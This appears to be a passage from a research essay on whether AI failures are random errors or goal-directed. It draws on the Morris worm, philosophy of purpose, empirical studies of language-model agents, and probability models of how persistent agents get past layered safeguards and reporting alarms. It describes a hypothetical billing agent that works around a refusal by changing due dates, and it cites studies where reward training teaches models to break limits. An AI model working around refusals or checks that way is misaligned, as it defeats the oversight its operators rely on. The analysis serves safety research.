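Suppose each of two models accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 percent of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises that share to about 10 percent, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to about 8 percent. Halving each model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower it to about 4 percent.

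Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same with 15 real models, reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When they read the judgments another way, that share rose slightly.

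These results are evidence against the idea that undirected errors are scattered at random across models, as Knight and Leveson's results were for human programmers. How much one model varies between attempts is a separate question. The results do not show that the errors are directed at a goal, because two students who learned from the same faulty textbook can also give the same wrong answer without aiming for it.

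### The Morris worm

A program that copies itself is a harder case for the locality argument. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm that broke into computers over a network and copied itself onto them. The network had 60,000 host computers (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989, *With Microscope and Tweezers*). The worm reached thousands of them and disrupted connections for many days (Spafford, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*).

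Morris had tried to limit the copying. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, drawing on court documents, explains that the worm checked whether certain machines already had a copy and skipped those that reported one. But Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one.

If the worm had always skipped machines that reported being infected, its reproduction number $m$ would have fallen towards zero as it ran out of uninfected machines. Under Morris's rule, a copy makes an average of one new copy for every seven infected machines it contacts. If copies contact more than seven each on average, $m$ stays above 1 even when every machine is infected. The copies then pile up on the same computers and slow them down.

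Morris meant his worm to spread, and he chose the flaws that let it into other people's machines. The overload was a mistake caused by a badly chosen number, and nothing in the worm was aimed at causing it. The worm still gained the use of more machines as it multiplied, so it is a counterexample to both the premise that a failing system's power does not grow and the premise that its effects fade.

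The rule about every seventh yes also looks like resistance to repair, but it was Morris who anticipated a single countermeasure and wrote a response to it before releasing the worm. If administrators did something he had not expected, the worm could not detect it and switch to a method that wasn't already in its code, and people eventually eradicated it.

Copies of a program can adapt without planning if they vary at random and the ones that get past a defence keep copying, as bacteria do when they become resistant to a drug. That would be selection, so the harm would no longer come from an undirected error in the sense used here. The Morris worm did not evolve this way.

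Undirected errors can be very large and can strike everywhere at once, but they do not adapt to repairs. Identical failing copies are easier to repair because a fix that works on one works on all. CrowdStrike stopped distributing its fault to customers by withdrawing one file. Language models that share a mistake are harder to fix because each developer has to correct its own model, but the mistake does not adapt to the correction. By contrast, when the accounting system blocked the billing agent's cancellations, the agent looked for a way around the block.

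## What makes behaviour goal-directed

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James used iron filings and Romeo to contrast mechanical movement with goal-directed behaviour. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo's end is fixed and he can change his path indefinitely, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the magnet depends on what happens to be in the way.

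In James's other example, air bubbles rise through a pail of water into an inverted jar full of water, collect under its bottom, and stay there. A frog in the same position swims up, hits the glass, and then explores until it goes back down and out under the rim. James also describes physiologists' experiments on headless frogs. When they put acid on a frog's right knee, the right foot wiped it off, and when they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Some of the physiologists concluded that the spinal cord is intelligent. James does not take a side on that. He cites the case to show that their evidence was the frog's reaching the same result by other means after the first had failed.

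Iron filings drawn to a magnet and Romeo drawn to Juliet behave alike until a card blocks the filings or a wall blocks Romeo. Similarly, a billing agent that nobody has ever blocked may look just like a simple program that follows the rule "cancel every debt on the overdue list".

### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers tried to describe this behaviour without mentioning love or desire. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in 1943 that behaviour is purposeful when it is guided by feedback. A target-seeking torpedo, for instance, keeps comparing its heading with the target's position and correcting its course until it hits. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls such theories "cybernetic" and traces them to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied what animals do rather than their inner states.

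In the 1970s the philosopher Ernest Nagel identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence means continuing towards the same outcome after being blocked or disturbed. Plasticity means being able to reach that outcome by different routes. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with at least two partly independent components.

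The filings show persistence but no plasticity, as does a program that resends a failed payment every second for a week. An assistant that had five ways to collect a debt but gave up after the first refusal would have plasticity but lack persistence. The billing agent had both, since it turned to the due dates when it could no longer cancel debts.

### Systems that return to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) applies a similar idea to physical systems in general. It defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from any of a large set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target states, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way.

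Some ordinary computer code passes this test. Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess $x$ and repeatedly replacing it with

$$x - 0.004\,x\,(x^2-2)$$

From a guess of 1, the first step gives 1.004, and the guesses climb to 1.414. If someone changes the stored guess to 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916 and the guesses come back down to 1.414. Most code would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Some starting guesses fail, although Flint writes that any will work. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 30 makes each step overshoot further than the last. Flint notes elsewhere in the essay that every basin, the set of starting points that lead to the target, has limits.

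Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap fails the test, because nothing brings back a drop that is already outside. Billiard balls fail too, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A ball in a valley passes weakly. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a small barrier will stop it. If we add a robot to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint describes a series of systems between the ball alone and the ball with a capable robot, and concludes that robustness increases along the series without a sharp boundary. This supports the view that bugs and agents differ only in degree.

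Flint also describes "retargetability" and suggests that it may be close to what people mean by an agent. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, just as skilfully, but no comparably small change to the ball would make it roll uphill. An ordinary bug in a retargetable system can therefore redirect its skill towards a different goal, as happened when OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of GPT-2's reward.

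However, Flint's definition includes many systems that don't work out what to do next. An epidemic moves a population towards infection from many starting points and recovers from many setbacks, and a tree grows back after someone cuts it down.

### Goals as a way of predicting

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system has goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them, whatever is going on inside. You can predict an alarm clock from its physics, or more easily from what its designer built it to do. Neither method is practical for a strong chess program. Its opponent does better to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, work out the best move, and expect that move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance.

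A thermostat passes this test, but assuming it has a goal adds little, since anyone who knows the wiring can predict its behaviour just as well. The assumption is much more useful for the billing agent. Someone who knows only that the agent is trying to shorten the list could guess that it will look for another function when the accounting system rejects a cancellation, which they could not predict by reading its billions of parameters.

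Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in 2024. Roughly, a system is goal-directed towards a score to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimizing that score. A mouse that turns towards the cheese at every junction of a maze rates highly, and one that turns at random rates zero.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. In a maze with no cheese, every path is as good as any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering. If there is cheese, the mouse might want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. With a second mouse competing for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They conclude that the measure describes how well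 a chosen model fits a system.

Behaviour rarely fits only one goal, but predicting it may not require knowing which goal is the right one. If the mouse will run for the cheese under any of the three descriptions, someone guarding the cheese can ignore the difference. The difference matters when descriptions that agreed in every test lead to different predictions in a new situation, as with Hubinger and colleagues' agent that could have learned to seek either doors or red things.

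### Planning with a model of the world

Carlsmith's standard of agentic planning is stricter because it requires plans based on a model of the world. The usual example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, whereas pulling your hand off a hot stove is more like a reflex. Carlsmith emphasizes planning partly because people so readily describe things as "trying". They might say a microwave is "trying" to warm your food, but few would say it is planning to.

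To pass this test, a system must choose its output because of what the output would bring about. Thermostats, forest fires, bottle caps, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random all fail. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, passes. As far as Carlsmith understands them, various self-driving cars do too. A system does not pass just because it writes an excellent business plan on request.

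Carlsmith's test is whether we can predict what a system does by assuming that it plans, which makes his view closer to Dennett's than it first appears. The test does not require a written-down objective, a permanent goal or a single planning component. It leaves some cases undecided, including AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft.

Carlsmith adds a separate condition, "strategic awareness", which a system meets if its model of the world is broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo plans well, but its model covers only the game of Go, so it cannot make plans about the people who might switch it off. How dangerous a planner is depends on what its model covers as well as how well it plans.

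### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the four tests to seven cases.

| Case | Finds another route when blocked | Returns to a target after disturbance | A goal helps predict it | Plans with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing billing program | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, within limits | Slightly | No |
| Retry loop that overloads a server | No | Yes, to overload | No | No |
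| Forest fire | Partly | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Virus spreading in a population | Yes, over generations | Yes | Partly | No |
| Route planner that sends cars into an unseen jam | Yes, for closures on its map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Billing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The retry loop is the strangest case because the overload it causes can return after an engineer clears it. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and customers' computers send it 80 new ones. Each computer resends its request if it gets no reply within a second. After a brief fault, the queue is so long that every reply takes more than a second, so every request arrives at least twice. The server now receives at least 160 requests a second, and the queue keeps growing. An engineer takes the server down for five seconds to clear the queue, but by then 400 customers are waiting. Their requests all arrive when the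 server comes back, and the overload returns.

By Flint's definition, this is arguably an optimizing system with overload as its target, because it reaches overload from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. But each computer follows one fixed rule, and nothing in the system chose that rule for its effect on the queue. The overload is an undirected error that is hard to get rid of. Returning to a bad state is therefore weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour.

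The virus is harder to classify because it does find new routes, but only through selection over many infections, as drug-resistant bacteria do. The billing agent found its second route within one task. People trying to stop either one will care more about how fast it finds new routes than about whether it is planning.

The route planner passes every test for goal-directedness, but routing the driver into a traffic jam was not a goal-directed failure. The planner searched for a quick route and picked this road because its map showed no traffic. The delay contributed nothing to the road's score, and the same planner would avoid the road if it had live traffic data. Planners can make undirected errors, so classifying a system as goal-directed does not tell us whether a particular failure is goal-directed.

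### Strategic and agnostic failures

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, formally distinguish two kinds of AI failure. They object that counting every unforeseen harm as AI misalignment would make all technology misaligned, including the combustion engine. They call a failure "strategic" if the learner changes the world while optimizing its reward, and "agnostic" if the world changes only later, as a side effect.

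One example of a strategic failure is a fleet of self-driving cars that keeps learning on the road. The designers reward it for avoiding accidents, driving close to the speed limit and giving a smooth ride. One day all the cars stop. The passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive away empty at exactly the speed limit, which earns a nearly perfect score. An example of an agnostic failure is Netflix, which learned viewers' tastes from past records. Binge-watching emerged only after the company launched the recommendations.

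The two kinds of learning differ in what the learner can affect. A learner that works from data looks for a function $h$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(x,y,h(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is an example, $y$ the correct answer, $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer, and $D$ the distribution from which the examples come. A learner that works from experience looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes

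$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a history of states and actions and $R$ is the reward. The distribution $D$ does not depend on $h$, so the first learner can improve only by giving better answers. But $P_\pi$ does depend on $\pi$, so the second learner can improve by making high-scoring histories more likely.

The formal definition uses a "buffered environment", in effect a simulator, and a verifier that labels each history of states as acceptable or not. A learner is $\delta$-non-strategic if it learns in the simulator and its final policy produces acceptable histories there with probability at least $1-\delta$.

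Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that learning from fixed data is non-strategic. They treat the data set as the simulator. In each round, the simulator draws an example at random and the learner answers, but the answer doesn't affect the next draw. The verifier sees only the examples, so the histories it sees are the same for every possible $h$, and data that were acceptable originally stay acceptable.

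The proof is correct, but much of its conclusion depends on the verifier not seeing the learner's answers. A program trained on hospital records could recommend lethal doses, and the histories would look as acceptable as before. If the verifier also saw the recommendations, the argument would fail. The theorem shows that the learner did not improve its score by altering its examples, but not that its answers are safe to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a non-strategic learner can still cause a catastrophe after release, but they attribute this to "butterfly effects" or malicious use, which they consider problems of technology in general.

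They offer a test for a learner trained by reward in a simulator. If people check $\ln(1/\nu)/\delta$ randomly chosen histories and find them all acceptable, they can be confident at level $1-\nu$ that at least a share $1-\delta$ of all histories would be acceptable. For 99 percent confidence that at most one history in a thousand is bad, this takes about 4,605 checks. Bishop and colleagues' example of a system that survived 4,602 tests uses the same calculation and gives nearly the same number. On this account, engineers can test a reward-trained agent much as they would test other software.

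The test assumes that a person watching a history can tell whether it is acceptable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that people can always do this. They imagine a chatbot, rewarded for making people happy, that learns to make them less intelligent because less intelligent people tend to be happier. If the simulator does not represent intelligence explicitly, the people checking the histories would see only happy users.

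### Whether the line falls in the right place

The theorem about fixed data covers only part of how developers build today's agents. They first train a model on text, which is learning from data, and then reward it for completing tasks by issuing commands that change files and records. In the second stage, the model can earn reward by changing the world, even if that world is only a test copy. If training stays inside the copy, the agent may still count as non-strategic, provided people check its behaviour and can recognize what is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call training by reward in the real world categorically unsafe. In 2020 they also warned that companies might release a product built from data and then keep training it by reward on the public, which they noted would need no new technology.

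Their distinction is between ways of learning, which is not quite the same as a distinction between ways of acting. A route planner can search a map without ever receiving a reward. A model trained only on text has still read about many people getting round obstacles, and may imitate them once someone connects it to an accounting system. Conversely, a heating controller that learns by reward in a real building is strategic in the informal sense, though it can only turn the boiler up or down.

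Data are also less fixed than the theorem assumes. Suppose a video service retrains its recommender every month on what customers watched after last month's recommendations. Each round of training is agnostic, but if the company tries several versions and keeps whichever produced the most viewing, it is selecting for changes in its viewers.

The informal distinction holds up better in these cases than the formal one. In the car example, the learner settled on driving empty because it raised the score. Binge-watching did not raise the score of Netflix's recommender during training. For a plan that an agent makes after training, we can likewise ask whether the harmful outcome, or the step that caused it, was part of why the agent chose the plan. It was for the billing agent's cancellations, but not for the route planner's jam. Two failures can therefore differ in kind even if the systems that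 produce them differ only in degree.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by measuring goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score at full capability} - \text{random score}}$$

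In one experiment, models built towers from simulated blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. Suppose that choosing two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, that a model would reach 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and that it actually reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice. A model that measures badly would still score 1 if it used its full ability.

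The researchers tested how carefully each model could measure by giving it measuring as a separate task. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. In another test, a model's tower collapsed at a preset height, and the researchers recorded how much of it the model rebuilt. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main measure also rebuilt more.

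Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date. The measure also covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may have other goals from its training, such as keeping its answers short, which would lower its score. A high score is not necessarily good either. The billing agent would score very well on "clear the overdue list", and Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on not pursuing a goal by every available means.

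In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal representations of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the researchers added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

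The researchers then trained a second program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model represented the walls, itself and the goal. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Such moves would be competent steps based on a mistaken map, like the route planner's. The figure probably overstates how common they were. There are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so some wrong moves would match the reconstructed map by luck. In the most maze-like grids, where luck helps less, the share was 37.4 percent.

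Dennett thinks a system can be goal-directed without a goal existing inside it, but other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, disagree. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for an internal goal in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes code. They gave it lists of small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads (components that bring information from earlier text to the current position) whose output represented the next task. From this output they could usually get a correct description of the task before the model began to write the code for it. When they copied the output into a program in another language, the model usually started the same task there in that language's own syntax, which is a fairly literal form of plasticity.

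Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model kept rereading the task list and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than storing the goal and carrying it forward. When they made a larger set of 250 heads read a different task list, the model switched to that list's next task about 94 percent of the time. It is therefore highly retargetable in Flint's sense. They also report that models of this size do not reliably keep to a goal when they meet an unexpected obstacle, so this model had plasticity without much persistence.

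Newer agents keep going for longer but still stop early. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of items of a given kind from a collection of code. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, often succeeded when asked for 50 items, but when asked for 100, each succeeded in only three of nine attempts per condition.

Ordinary code could supply much of the missing persistence. Cai and colleagues put a simple control program around a language model to record what it had already submitted, move its searches on to unseen pages and stop it from finishing early. With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 31 to 69 percent in one set-up and from 17 to 78 percent in another. Preventing the model from finishing was not enough by itself, because the model kept submitting duplicates. The control program has no objective and makes no plans, yet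 the combined system persists far better than the model alone. Tests of an agent's persistence therefore need to cover the whole system, including the code around the model.

Some researchers want to turn such measurements into rules. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system on purpose, foresight and other dimensions. The test is based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. On persistence, a system that abandons a task immediately is at level 0, and one that continues for two or three steps is at level 1. The levels are meant as thresholds for managing risk. Regulators often set thresholds on continuous quantities, such as speed, and can do so here without settling whether systems on either side differ in kind.

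## How safeguards fare against random errors and against search

The third premise of the locality argument is that safeguards that stop most errors stop nearly all of the harm. Engineers often rate a safeguard by the share of errors it stops. A safeguard that stops the same share of an agent's attempts gives much less protection if the agent can look for another way each time it is blocked.

### Three safeguards

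Suppose a company puts three safeguards between its billing agent and its accounts: a permission check, a limit on how much one command can change, and a review by an accountant. Each stops 90 percent of the harmful actions that reach it, and they fail independently. These figures are illustrative.

A random error encounters the safeguards once, so it passes all three with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. The chance that at least one of twenty separate random errors passes all three is $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2 percent.

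Suppose an agent notices which safeguard stopped it and tries another route past that safeguard, with up to twenty routes for each one. If each route has an independent 10 percent chance of working, the agent passes any one safeguard with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$ and all three with probability 0.68.

Some of this advantage comes from making more attempts, up to sixty in all. But sixty random errors would have only a 6 percent chance between them. The agent does so much better mainly because it keeps its place. Once it has found a way past the permission check, it can use that way again, whereas each new random error has to pass all three safeguards from the beginning. If $k$ safeguards each let through a share $p$ of attempts, the average number of attempts before one gets past them all is

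$$\frac{1}{p^k}\ \text{for random errors} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{k}{p}\ \text{for an agent that keeps its place}$$

With three safeguards, that is 1,000 random errors or 30 attempts by the agent. A fourth safeguard would raise this to 10,000 errors or 40 attempts.

### Blocking and reporting

So far the safeguards only block. Suppose that each blocked attempt also triggers a report with probability $r$, and that a report ends the run. An agent with unlimited tries then passes one safeguard with probability

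$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the agent passes any one safeguard with probability 0.53 and all three with probability 0.15. With $r = 0.5$, the probability of passing all three falls to 0.006. If every blocked attempt led to a report ($r = 1$), the agent would get only one try at each safeguard and would be no more likely to get through than a single random error.

If blocked attempts went unreported, an agent with unlimited independent routes would be certain to get through eventually. Even an alarm that reports only one blocked attempt in ten therefore helps a great deal, because each further attempt could get the agent caught.

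The report has to stop the agent, though. If it sits in a log that nobody reads until Monday, $r$ is zero all weekend. Alarms also go off for harmless reasons. Suppose an agent doing legitimate work runs into five refusals a day. If each has a 50 percent chance of ending the run, the agent will get through only about 3 percent of its days uninterrupted, and the company will be tempted to turn the alarms down.

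### How different the routes are

The figure of 0.68 depends mainly on the twenty routes being independent. If a safeguard that stops one route also stops all the others, the extra tries add nothing and the agent's chance falls back to 0.001, so persistence helps here only if the agent can also vary its approach.

Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that half of all safeguards block every route and the other half leave 20 percent of routes open. On average they still stop 90 percent of random errors, so a tester measuring that rate would see no difference. But the agent would get past a safeguard picked at random with probability 0.49, and past all three with probability 0.12 instead of 0.68.

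*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) distinguishes shallow constraints from deeper ones, which helps to explain when routes will fail together. A shallow constraint is easy to specify but stops serving its purpose once something optimizes against it. For example, a ban on explicitly false statements still lets a speaker mislead people by choosing which facts to reveal. Deeper constraints tend to refer to outcomes, such as whether the listener ended up with less accurate beliefs.

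A rule against cancelling debts is shallow in this sense, because moving the due dates is a separate route with its own chance of success. A rule that customers leave the overdue list only when their money arrives would stop both routes, since neither brings in money. Barnett and Gillen think such rules are hard to write, though not impossible, because an agent searching creatively for ways to reach an outcome will tend to find loopholes.

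The model also assumes that the agent learns which safeguard blocked it. If the system checked each action against all three safeguards and returned only a single yes or no, the agent would need one action that passed all three, and twenty independent tries would give it a 2 percent chance of finding one. However, people whose legitimate requests were refused would not learn why either.

Independence between the safeguards matters most for random errors. Kohli's nine AI judges made so many of the same mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. If three safeguards had exactly the same blind spots, a random error would pass them all with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001, while the searching agent's chance of getting past all three would rise only from 0.68 to 0.88.

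### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Security engineers have long distinguished chance faults from the actions of an intelligent opponent. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to establish whom they are dealing with. Although a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, a serious flaw in one published in 1982 went unnoticed for twelve years, and an attack on another, which Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for seventeen.

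Random noise on the line would have been very unlikely to exploit these flaws, because exploiting them took several well-chosen messages in the right order. Anderson and Needham compare designing against such attacks to programming a computer that gives answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call this machine Satan's computer, in contrast to the more familiar Murphy's computer, on which things merely go wrong. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes the opponent as trying to cause the worst possible failure at the worst possible time, "again and again".

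The flaws were ordinary bugs, and several protocols could be repaired by adding the participants' names to the messages. Anderson and Needham also cite surveys of banks and utility meters in which most security failures came from people exploiting design and management blunders. This gives some support to the view that AI failures are ordinary engineering failures, since each bug engineers remove is one fewer for a searching agent to find. But a flaw that had caused no known trouble for seventeen years became serious once somebody looked for it, so a safeguard's good record against random errors is poor evidence of how it will fare against search.

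Directed damage can also be much worse than random damage of the same size. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), simulated networks of 10,000 nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In a type of network where a few hubs have very many links, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random left the average length unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 percent at random made no difference to the average length, but removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it.

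*Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a 2001 review, reports a similar gap for food webs. It estimates that they would hold together until about 95 percent of species had disappeared at random, but they broke up after losing about 20 percent when the best-connected species went first.

The gap depends on the network having hubs. When Albert and colleagues gave every node roughly the same number of links, removing the best-connected nodes did little more damage than removing nodes at random. A record of surviving random faults is therefore most misleading about targeted attacks when a few parts of a system matter far more than the rest. The simulations can also understate the harm from random faults, because removing a node puts no extra load on its neighbours. They therefore cannot reproduce the power grid failure, in which an undirected error spread.

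### Search without malice

The opponents in these examples want to cause damage, but the billing agent's only goal is a short list. Garrabrant argues in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) that any optimization, adversarial or not, can turn small probabilities into large ones.

The essay's example uses random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number exceeds 4 about 0.003 percent of the time. (Garrabrant gives 0.006 percent, which also counts numbers below −4.) But the largest of 100,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 96 percent of the time. Picking the largest number makes an extreme result likely, even without an attacker.

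The same thing happens when an agent searches with a faulty score. If a bug makes one action in a thousand look far better than it is, an agent that chose at random would pick an overrated action 0.1 percent of the time, while one that compared a thousand random actions and took the highest score would pick one 63 percent of the time. The bug is an undirected error, since nothing selected it for its effects, but the agent's search favors the actions it affects.

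Garrabrant adds that strong search can make the result depend on tiny differences in the target. If we pick ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and choose the one furthest from 0.499, it will lie near the top of the range about 51 percent of the time. With ten thousand numbers, the one furthest from 0.499 will almost certainly be very close to 1, while the one furthest from 0.501 will almost certainly be very close to 0.

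This is good evidence that malice is not the important difference, but it does not show a difference in kind, because the effect grows smoothly with the number of options a system compares. Even a program that compares two options shows a little of it.

### Whether useful agents must overcome obstacles

Barnett and Gillen argue that if developers tried to avoid the problem by building agents that do not search for ways around obstacles, those agents could not do the most valuable work, by which they mean large research projects such as curing cancer. Nobody knows the steps of such a project in advance, so people can specify it only by its outcome. The obstacles will be new and varied, and working out a response to each one beforehand would take far too much computation. A capable system must therefore search for actions that lead to the outcome as it works.

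They define a purely outcome-based goal as one for which

$$\mathrm{MI}(a;\, g \mid s) \le \epsilon$$

Here $a$ is the agent's early actions, $s$ the later state of the world, $g$ whether the agent reached its goal, and $\epsilon$ a small number. $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing from knowing another. Once we know the later state, we learn almost nothing more about whether the agent reached its goal from knowing its early actions. If the billing agent's goal concerns only the length of the overdue list, a cancelled debt counts the same as a paid one.

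Barnett and Gillen then argue by induction that if an AI system has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same class, which could be a permission check.

They expect such a system to pursue outcomes within constraints rather than without limit, and the danger they describe comes from getting either the outcomes or the constraints wrong. They also accept that AI systems can be useful and safe on easier tasks, such as writing simple code.

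One objection to this induction is that a refusal, unlike a broken machine, may reflect a decision about what the agent should do. When the accounting system blocks a cancellation, for example, someone may have decided that the agent should not cancel debts. An agent could be very good at working around missing data or an unreliable supplier and still stop and ask when it meets a refusal. The induction fails if the agent treats refusals differently from other obstacles, and developers may be able to train it to do so.

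Some developers already want one agent that can both defer to the user and work around obstacles. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes training a phone agent to hand control back to the user before a payment or a deletion, and a later stage of training in which the agent learns to get past unforeseen obstacles by trying its own solutions.

The most direct test of the reply is *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), which trained a small language model on tasks such as completing computing jobs with a limited number of calls to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit but nothing enforced it, and the model could always score higher by breaking the rules than by keeping them. Before training, it finished the job within the rules in 72.9 percent of attempts. Training on the task score alone reduced this to 25.0 percent, while training the original model with a fixed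 penalty for any violation raised it to 91.7 percent.

When the instructions granted a larger allowance, the model trained with the penalty used it and did more work than it had before training, so the penalty did not simply make it do less. On new tasks in which the rules for approval changed partway through, it finished safely in 89.1 percent of attempts, compared with 53.1 percent for the version trained on the score alone.

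These results support both sides. Rewarding only the outcome taught the model to ignore limits, as Barnett and Gillen would expect. But with a simple penalty in place from the start, the model obeyed the limits more often than it had before training. When Shen added the penalty only after a model had learned to break the rules, the penalty only partly corrected the behaviour. The penalty relied on a program that checked every run for violations. A violation that the program missed would keep its full reward, and because training is itself a search, it would be likely to find that violation, by Garrabrant's argument.

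Developers can also train agents to ask for information they lack. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed essential information from programming and database tasks and let agents ask for it. Leading models rarely asked the right questions at the right time. The researchers then trained a model by rewarding each useful question with 0.3 points and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. In these tasks, though, asking was the only way to succeed, so the agent had no reason to prefer a forbidden route.

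Permission to stop is a less reliable safeguard than training. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, 12 of 13 agents stopped correctly less than half the time when a prerequisite had failed, even though their instructions allowed them to stop. Agents may find a clear refusal easier to respect. In *DelegationBench* (2026), agents were denied an action in 268 valid cases and never took the denied action.

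Giving agents a dedicated way to hand a task back can also help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a tool that reports an obstacle to a human and ends the run. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the share of runs that continued until they exhausted their budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The share in which an agent tried something unsafe after seeing enough to know it was stuck fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. The tool made the agents slightly less useful, since in ten runs they gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

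In the model with three safeguards, such training lowers the share of agents that keep searching after a refusal. If only one in ten kept searching, the average chance of passing all three safeguards would fall from 0.68 to about 0.07, still nearly seventy times the 0.001 chance for a random error. If, in addition, half of all blocked attempts led to a report that ended the run, the average chance would fall to about 0.0015, close to that of a random error.

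## Mistaken beliefs, mistaken objectives and acceptance of correction

In section 32 of *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man going round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Both lists should match the basket. If the shopper's list has butter on it but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has made a mistake and should go back for butter, because changing the word on his list would not correct it. If the detective's list has butter on it, the detective should change the word to "margarine".

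Neither comparison would reveal a mistake in the list itself. Suppose the man's wife wrote the list and put down margarine when she wanted butter. If he buys margarine and the detective records it, his purchase matches both the list and the record, but she doesn't get the butter.

An AI agent can fail in similar ways. It can carry out a sound plan badly, like the shopper who picks up the wrong packet. It can have a false belief about the world, like the detective who makes a wrong entry. Or it can faithfully pursue a mistaken objective, like a shopper whose list is wrong. The fourth premise of the locality argument, that a failing system does not resist repair, is least secure in this last case.

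### Slips, false beliefs and wrong objectives
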